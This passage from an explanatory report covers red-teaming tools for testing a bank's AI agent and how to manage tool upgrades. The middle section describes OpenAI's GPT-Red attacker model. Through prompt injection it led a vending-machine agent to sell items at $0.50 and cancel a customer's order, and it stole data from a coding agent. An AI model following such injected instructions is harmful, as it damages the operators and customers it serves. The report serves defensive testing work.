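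Commercial tools can change owners too. Three of the six commercial platforms in the index announced a sale between 3 November 2025 and 3 November 2026: SPLX to Zscaler, Enkrypt AI to Anaconda and Dreadnode to CrowdStrike. The Dreadnode sale had not closed when the index was updated.

### Attacks that stay private

A public tool contains only some of the attacks its developers know. The paid edition of Mozilla's 0DIN scanner includes nearly 500 bug bounty probes for weaknesses that Mozilla hasn't yet disclosed, while the free edition includes six bug bounty probes. Mozilla released those six after the techniques had stopped working on the systems where researchers found them.

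Mozilla can sell the probes it holds back, but a free scan doesn't include them. The bank's agent could withstand all the public probes and still fail many of the private ones, and the bank wouldn't know unless it paid or found the weaknesses itself.

GPT-Red is even harder to obtain because OpenAI doesn't sell it. OpenAI trained it through self-play, in which GPT-Red learned to attack a group of defending models while they learned to resist. GPT-Red earned a reward when it caused a genuine failure, such as a successful prompt injection. A defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task, so it couldn't succeed by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI writes that by the end of training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5.

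In a test of prompt injection against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. OpenAI ran the comparison itself and doesn't state in its announcement how many attempts each side made, which can greatly affect success rates. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

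A third test is more relevant to public tools, because their attacker models are mostly general models instructed to attack. In this test, GPT-Red stole data from a coding agent in more scenarios than GPT-5.5 did with such instructions, and used fewer tokens. The test had only ten scenarios, so it gives at best a rough idea of GPT-Red's advantage.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that attackers can't use it. Even users of Promptfoo, which OpenAI owns, can't run it. The computing alone for such work would cost more than most teams could afford. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. At the $1.40 to $2.80 an hour implied by the *AgenticRed* estimate, that would cost about $1 million to $2 million.

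A public tool's attacks may still resemble those that a bank's agent faces every day, since most attackers don't have GPT-Red either. The tool's attacks are a poorer guide to what a well-funded attacker could do.

### A routine for upgrades

The bank could upgrade its tool every three months, and sooner for security fixes or when the tool can't connect to a new model. A team that installs every update immediately can't tell whether a new score reflects the agent or the tool, but if it never upgrades, its adapters will eventually stop working and developers will already know its attacks.

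1. Between upgrades, run one exact version of the tool and its packages. Record the releases of the target, attacker and judge models with every result.
2. Save each prompt, reply and label. Garak's report and PyRIT's database already hold these, and Microsoft's guide explains that PyRIT lets testers swap one evaluator for another. Because PyRIT's database format can change, the bank should also keep a copy in a plain text format.
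3. Before upgrading, read the release notes for changes to attacks, evaluators and default settings as well as for renamed components.
4. Install the new version in a separate environment, and run both versions against the same unchanged agent on the same day. This is the overlap run.
5. Have the new evaluator judge the old version's replies.
6. Replace some of the generated attacks with fresh ones, but keep a fixed set for comparisons over time.

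The fifth step separates the effect of the evaluator from the effect of the attacks. Let R(a, e) be the ASR with attacks from version a and the evaluator from version e. The total change is then

R(new, new) − R(old, old) = [R(old, new) − R(old, old)] + [R(new, new) − R(old, new)].

The first bracket is the effect of the new evaluator, because the replies are the same. The second is the combined effect of the new attacks, any changes to the adapter and settings, and random variation in the agent's replies.

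Suppose each version sends 500 attacks. The old version reports an attack success rate of 12%, the new evaluator gives 8% for the same replies, and the complete new version reports 11%. The new evaluator lowered the rate by four points and the new attacks raised it by three, so a chart would show a one-point improvement even though nobody changed the agent. The four-point change comes from identical replies, so a reviewer can read the ones whose labels changed and decide which evaluator was right. The three-point change could be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 3.6 points either way.

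Judging the saved replies again doesn't use the target, and would cost about $5 for 1,800 replies at the prices Erez and colleagues paid. The overlap run costs as much as one extra scan. After the upgrade, the bank should start a new line on its chart instead of extending the old one, and keep the old version installed until developers have fixed any scripts that the upgrade broke.
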